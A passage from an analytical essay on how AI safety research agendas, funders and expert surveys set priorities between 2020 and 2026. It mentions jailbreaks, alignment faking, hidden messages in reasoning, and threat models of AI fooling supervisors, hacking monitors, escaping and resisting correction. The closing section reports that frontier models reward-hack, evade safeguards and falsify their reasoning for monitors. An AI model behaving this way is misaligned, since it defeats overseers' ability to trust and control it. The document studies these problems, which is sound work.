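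The documents also do not rank their contents. The 2026 edition reports "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" and, a few sentences later, says that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. These statements are compatible if the contributors agreed on which items to list but not on their order. Ines and Paul, whose lists of problems were identical, could both have signed the document while still disagreeing about the ten research posts.

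The agreement does not commit anyone to spending money. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, so the participation of someone from OpenAI does not commit OpenAI to anything. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority call the document a "shared research agenda" and a "living document" that will change with feedback. They hope governments and developers will use it to plan, but they don't mention a fund to support it.

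Neither edition lists a contributor from a US federal agency, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies AI control, contributed in 2025, but nobody from either organisation is listed in the 2026 edition. That edition also dropped the heading for agent foundations, MIRI's speciality. This may be a coincidence, since the contributors changed in many other ways. The 2026 edition states that its contributors wrote it in English and represent only some parts of the world.

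### Lists with money behind them

Each topic a funder includes costs it money, so its choices are better evidence of what it thinks most important. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has run at least two grant programmes on different parts of the problem.

The Alignment Project is the larger of the two. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced it on 30 July 2025 as a global fund of over £15 million. The money comes from a coalition that includes the institute's Canadian counterpart, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and are open to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Successful applicants could also get computing time, and private investors offered capital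 to start-ups. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's announcement.

The fund grew quickly, to over £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported about 60 projects, so the average was roughly £450,000. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* adds that the projects were in eight countries and that a second round would open in the summer.

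The UK AI Security Institute's other programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funds work on societal resilience. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 projects to protect infrastructure and services such as hospitals, transport and financial markets. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's funding. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* gives resilience the same standing as its other three areas.

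The difference in size between the Alignment Project and the resilience grants reflects who was willing to contribute as well as what the institute thought important. Much of the Alignment Project's money came from companies and charities, and AI developers have an obvious use for research on making AI do what its developers intend. The resilience projects were also seed grants, which are meant to be small, and governments pay for hospitals and cyber defence from other budgets.

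A few months earlier, Open Philanthropy had published its own list, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which covered 21 research areas in five categories. Open Philanthropy worked with its technical advisers on the list, as it had on its 2016 assessment of MIRI. The call offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. That compares with about $7 million over three years in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

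One category in Open Philanthropy's reference guide (2025), adversarial machine learning, covers attacks on models and defences against them. Its topics include jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), tests of AI control, and unlearning that is hard to reverse. Another covers sophisticated misbehaviour by language models, such as pretending to be aligned or hiding messages in written reasoning. The guide also lists several ways of looking inside models, the theory of which solutions training tends to favour, "conceptual clarity" about the risks, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

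Much of Open Philanthropy's list also appears in the Singapore documents, including interpretability, jailbreaks, unlearning and models that hide what they can do. But none of Open Philanthropy's 21 titles mentions societal resilience, child safety or the psychological effects of chatbots, and the Singapore documents have nothing resembling the moonshots. Open Philanthropy could include a long shot on its own judgement, whereas the Singapore writers were looking for points of broad agreement. Open Philanthropy can't have taken the shared topics from the Singapore documents, because its applications closed on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the Singapore meeting, though the dates don't rule out influence in the other direction.

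Open Philanthropy did not announce how much money each of the 21 areas in its call for proposals would get, so the division would depend on who applied and how good their ideas were. An area with few specialists could end up with little money even if Open Philanthropy cared a lot about it.

### Scoring the priorities in AI security

Specialists have also begun to write lists for their own parts of the field. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, covers AI security, the area where AI meets cybersecurity. Its topics include protecting models from theft, judging how much they help hackers, and containing agents that may attack the computers they run on. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research institute RAND led the work. Unlike the Singapore documents, this agenda ranks its items and explains the ranking method.

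Gekker and colleagues began with five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, the researchers removed duplicates, and the participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way, and combined everything in a formula:

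*cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))*

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, so if three groups are already working on a problem, the formula divides the credit among four. The team ranked 68 projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and the two rankings are very different. It took the top ten from each and merged some similar projects, which left 18 priorities.

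| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Hardware that keeps a model encrypted while it runs | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| A public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

On these scores, the audit protocols were the only project in the top ten of both lists. The experts thought the collection of guidance was fairly unimportant, but it came first for cost-effectiveness because it would be easy to make and few people were making one.

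Gekker and colleagues calculated the importance scores by replacing the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and then averaging the results. This makes a 5 count for ten times as much as a 4. If every expert gives a project 4, it scores 10. If half give it 5 and the other half give it 2, it scores 50, although its ordinary average is 3.5. A project that some experts think vital can therefore rank above one that they all think useful.

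This affected which project came first. The published score and spread for the top-ranked deterrence strategy fit only one set of ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, which average exactly 4. Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies came second with 46.75, but its figures fit twelve ratings that average 4.33, and the experts disagreed about it much less. On a plain average, the two would swap places. The steeper scale is defensible, since a few projects may matter far more than the rest, but the exact order at the top depends on the scale and on a handful of people. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge the small groups and the transformed scores as limitations.

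They also disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments. Several of the priorities, including the audit protocols and a standard for simulated attacks, could bring Irregular business. The experts at the workshop gave the ratings, but Irregular's researchers helped design the process and draw up the list that the experts rated. RAND had independent reviewers check the method and the recommendations for bias.

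The project that came first, on deterring foreign governments, could hardly have appeared in the *Singapore Consensus*. The Singapore documents exclude policy, including deterrence, and are meant to identify research that the United States and China could share. Gekker and colleagues wrote partly for American officials, and their example of deterrence is a commitment to impose sanctions on a state that steals a model.

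Both groups still want companies and governments to share reports of serious incidents. At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for such reports, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

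## What surveys, interviews and counts of papers show, 2020 to 2026

Documents such as the Singapore Consensus are a poor guide to how much researchers disagree. Other evidence comes from counts of papers, inventories of research, interviews with experts and surveys in which experts scored research areas. None of these studies put the same questions to the same people in different years, so they cannot directly show whether agreement is growing. But a rough comparison suggests that researchers agree much more on the list of problems than on priorities or solutions.

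### Counting and sorting papers

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 on 11 topics, including value alignment, reward hacking, fairness and AI policy. They searched three academic databases and reworded each search until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. They found that research had increased significantly since 2015, with interpretability contributing most to the growth. Few papers dealt with reward hacking or with interruptibility, which is whether people can stop a system while it is running. Hardly anyone had published on AI policy before 2018.

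Juric and colleagues chose the topics beforehand, partly from DeepMind's three classes, so their count cannot show whether other researchers would have listed the same ones. It also includes papers by many people who probably did not think of themselves as safety researchers. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers listed fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, as a keyword. Meanwhile, a good deal of safety research appeared only on blogs, and MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work. Juric and colleagues called value alignment the most important topic in the long term, but this was their own judgement, not a result of the count. They also expected research on reward hacking and safe exploration to expand. Research on reward hacking did, but safe exploration lost attention once researchers turned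 to language models.

For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected alignment research from the various media in which people share it, and had an algorithm sort it without predefined categories. The algorithm produced five clusters, which the team treated as subfields developing in parallel within a quickly growing field. They noted that researchers had no universally accepted way of dividing the field. Their collection was missing some preprints. The algorithm also groups texts by their wording, so it may separate people who study the same problem under different names. Everitt and colleagues had found several problems with more than one name in 2018.

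Researchers still seem vague about what alignment means, eight years after Christiano tried to define it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) divides 497 papers on alignment into 206 technical and 291 sociotechnical ones. Annotators also recorded what AI was meant to be aligned with in each paper, and could give a paper more than one label. They marked 62 papers as aiming at safety and 69 as having no clear target, though other annotators might have found a target in some of those 69.

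### Three annual inventories

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is an annual inventory of research agendas that began in 2023. Its compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spend only an hour or two on each entry. The first edition included any agenda that the main compiler had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. When he entered the field, people had warned him that it was pre-paradigmatic. He decided they were right, because the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since. He also told readers that they would probably dislike how he divided the subject and that the text probably contained more than ten errors.

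The 2025 edition was more systematic. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the team collected more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, conferences and social media. Language models discarded links that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The models made systematic omissions, so the team went through the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. This left about 800 links under roughly 70 agendas. The team defined an agenda loosely, as work with similar methods or aims, or the same leading figures. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. Some mistakes remained. One research group wrote that the titles under its entry seemed to be invented, although the links were correct.

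The main headings changed with each edition. In 2023 they were understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. The 2024 edition added safety by design, for attempts to avoid deep learning. In 2025 the team replaced the division between understanding and control with one between black-box research, which works on a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box research, which examines its inner workings. The team also gave testing its own heading because it had grown so much.

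The old division was awkward for research with both purposes. Someone who looks inside a model for signs of lying may want both to understand the model and to stop it from lying. It is usually easier to tell whether a researcher has looked inside a model than why, but a newcomer learns less from the new headings about how the work might make AI safer.

The team also tried to have AI rebuild the classification from the papers, but stopped because the results "weren't very good". The team needed groups that would help a reader find out who was doing what, and an algorithm can sort papers into groups that don't do this. It expects to change its headings again, and describes the 2025 classification as specific to that year.

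The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase must have come from a more thorough search, because the team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have added only about 60 links.

The team also guessed which of 13 problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a list that a researcher known as davidad published in August 2023. The team calls them "orthodox" because they belong to one view of the field. The table gives the numbers from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025).

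| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Capable agents with different goals will all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined system might find a way out | 8 |
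| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Efforts to prevent catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| People may be unable to negotiate with a superintelligence over values | 3 |
| A humanlike mind is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may release an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
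| Plans that would prevent one may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The top three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches between agendas and problems. These problems closely resemble distributional shift, scalable oversight and value specification, which were all on published lists by 2016. The 2025 inventory uses some newer terms, but a researcher from 2016 would recognise the purpose of much of the work.

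These numbers are a poor measure of effort because the table counts each agenda once, however many people work on it. The 2023 edition estimated that some agendas had one person working on them and the largest had about 1,000. The review also leaves out policy, which helps explain some of the low numbers. For example, only three agendas address the risk of someone else releasing an unsafe system first.

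### What experts would put first

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them which research direction or other activity would do most to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, though all of them took the risk at least somewhat seriously. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, had the most support, with six of the 17 in favour and two against. Black-box tests and research related to governance had four supporters each. McLean warned that people who did not mention a view might still hold it, so these numbers are minimums.

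McLean also asked what mistakes the field had made, and found no consensus. Nine respondents thought people had relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight thought the community was too insular. Four found some public voices too extreme, whereas David Krueger thought researchers were too afraid to say that AI might take over. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, but one supported a pause. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. One respondent thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made the public and politicians take notice.

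The complaint about abstract arguments was the only one most respondents made, but the choice of respondents probably affected this result. McLean approached people at MIRI, but none was available. Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, defended MIRI's approach, pointing out that nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on when MIRI did much of its theoretical work. He now thought the best work was all empirical.

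O'Brien and colleagues set out to produce an actual ranking. For O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them replied between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey divided technical research into 105 areas. Respondents scored only areas they knew, showing on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The statement on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team then multiplied the two averages:

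*promise = average importance × average tractability*

The table shows part of the resulting ranking. It covers 76 areas, because the team dropped 29 that had too few scores.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
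| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 47 | Christiano's plan to train AIs in stages | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
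| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents clearly preferred practical testing to the theory of machine learning. They also gave high scores to research on groups of interacting agents, and the Singapore Consensus added a heading for that subject the next year. Access control was rated as important as tests for deception but came 44th, because experts doubted that spending $10 million on it would achieve much. A government with far more to spend might reasonably rank it near the top.

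The exact order depends on very few people. The survey collected 546 assessments, or about five for each area. Only three experts scored the importance of the area that came first, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

The 29 dropped areas include all 20 under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. The absence of these 20 reflects who answered the survey, and it fits the network study's finding that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own community. The ranking therefore cannot show whether those subjects matter less.

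The method also limits what the survey can show about priorities. Suppose Ines scores only supervision and Paul scores only safeguards for downloadable models, and each gives their own subject a 5. The survey would record strong support for both, even though Ines and Paul would divide ten research posts between the subjects in opposite ways. Scores from specialists may also hide disputes between schools. Christiano's plan and decision theory received nearly equal marks for tractability and differed by only 0.3 in importance. In 2017 Dewey had compared the two directly and favoured Christiano's. Opinion may have shifted by 2025, but mostly different experts may have scored each area, so the small gap could mean only that both groups valued their own subject.

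Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about 24 risks instead of areas of research. For five of the risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% even if people took practical measures to reduce the harm. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Weapons and cyberattacks are also prominent in the technical agendas, but environmental harm and unemployment are not. A funder who ranked problems by these estimates would have to look well beyond the 105 areas in the 2025 survey. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of the experts, who are also contributing authors, may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI.

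### What would count as a solution

Some of McLean's respondents disagreed about interpretability because they wanted different things from a safety method. Ajeya Cotra argued that researchers were already making progress with black-box tests, which might provide up to 85% of what they needed. People hoped that interpretability could provide 100%, she said, but they had no good definition of success and perhaps not enough time. Hubinger was mainly worried about deception. He said that developers have very little idea whether a given change to training makes a deceptive model more or less likely. He thought they could rule deception out only by examining the model's inner workings.

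Cotra and Hubinger could agree on every test result to date and still draw different conclusions. Cotra prefers a method that catches most dangerous behaviour soon to one that might catch all of it too late. Hubinger's argument is stronger if the tests are likely to miss deceptive models, because the 15% they miss would then contain the worst cases.

The 2025 survey gives some idea of how widespread such disagreements are. O'Brien and colleagues calculated the variance of the scores in each area, which is zero if everyone gives the same score and about 4 if half give a 1 and half a 5. Averaged across importance and tractability, the variance was lowest for detecting hidden capabilities (0.29, with 16 experts scoring) and highest for building verifiable and robust AI architectures (2.80).

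Only two sets of scores fit the published figures for the importance of such architectures. In both, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the top mark and at least three gave a 1 or a 2. Most of the experts thought the work vital and a sizeable minority saw little use in it, although the average of 3.92 suggests mild approval.

Four of the five areas with the least disagreement involve testing or monitoring, while most of the areas with the greatest disagreement involve ways of making systems safe or the theory behind them. Interpretability appears at both extremes. Experts agreed that checking and applying interpretability methods was worthwhile, and ranked that work 13th. They were divided over feature and circuit analysis, which examines a network piece by piece, and ranked it 60th. Of the seven who scored its importance, at least four gave it a 4 or 5 and at least two gave it a 1 or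 2. The votes in McLean's interviews had split similarly.

Testing may be easier to agree on because supporting it commits people to fewer claims. Cotra and Hubinger could both support a test that finds deception, since both would conclude that a model that failed it was unsafe, but they would disagree about a model that passed.

By November 2026, employees of leading laboratories disagreed about whether anyone could make the strongest models safe. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news outlet Axios that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, and researchers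 had found no technical solution. Some insiders thought they could still solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Her sources were concerned because more capable models are better at reward hacking, and may get round safeguards if that earns a higher score. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes conceal their reasoning, or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models more intelligent than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current methods would then "sort of go out the window". Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against statistical testing in 2013.

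Mills does not say how many people were on each side, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But some of the concern is on the record. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Mills's sources differed less over how serious the problem was than over whether they could expect a solution, which affects what they can accept in the meantime. Some employees were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for use inside the companies. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would give researchers time to look for a solution, but would do little to satisfy employees who think the training itself should stop. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of those employees' reasoning, saying, "Keeping a model internal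 doesn't make it safe."
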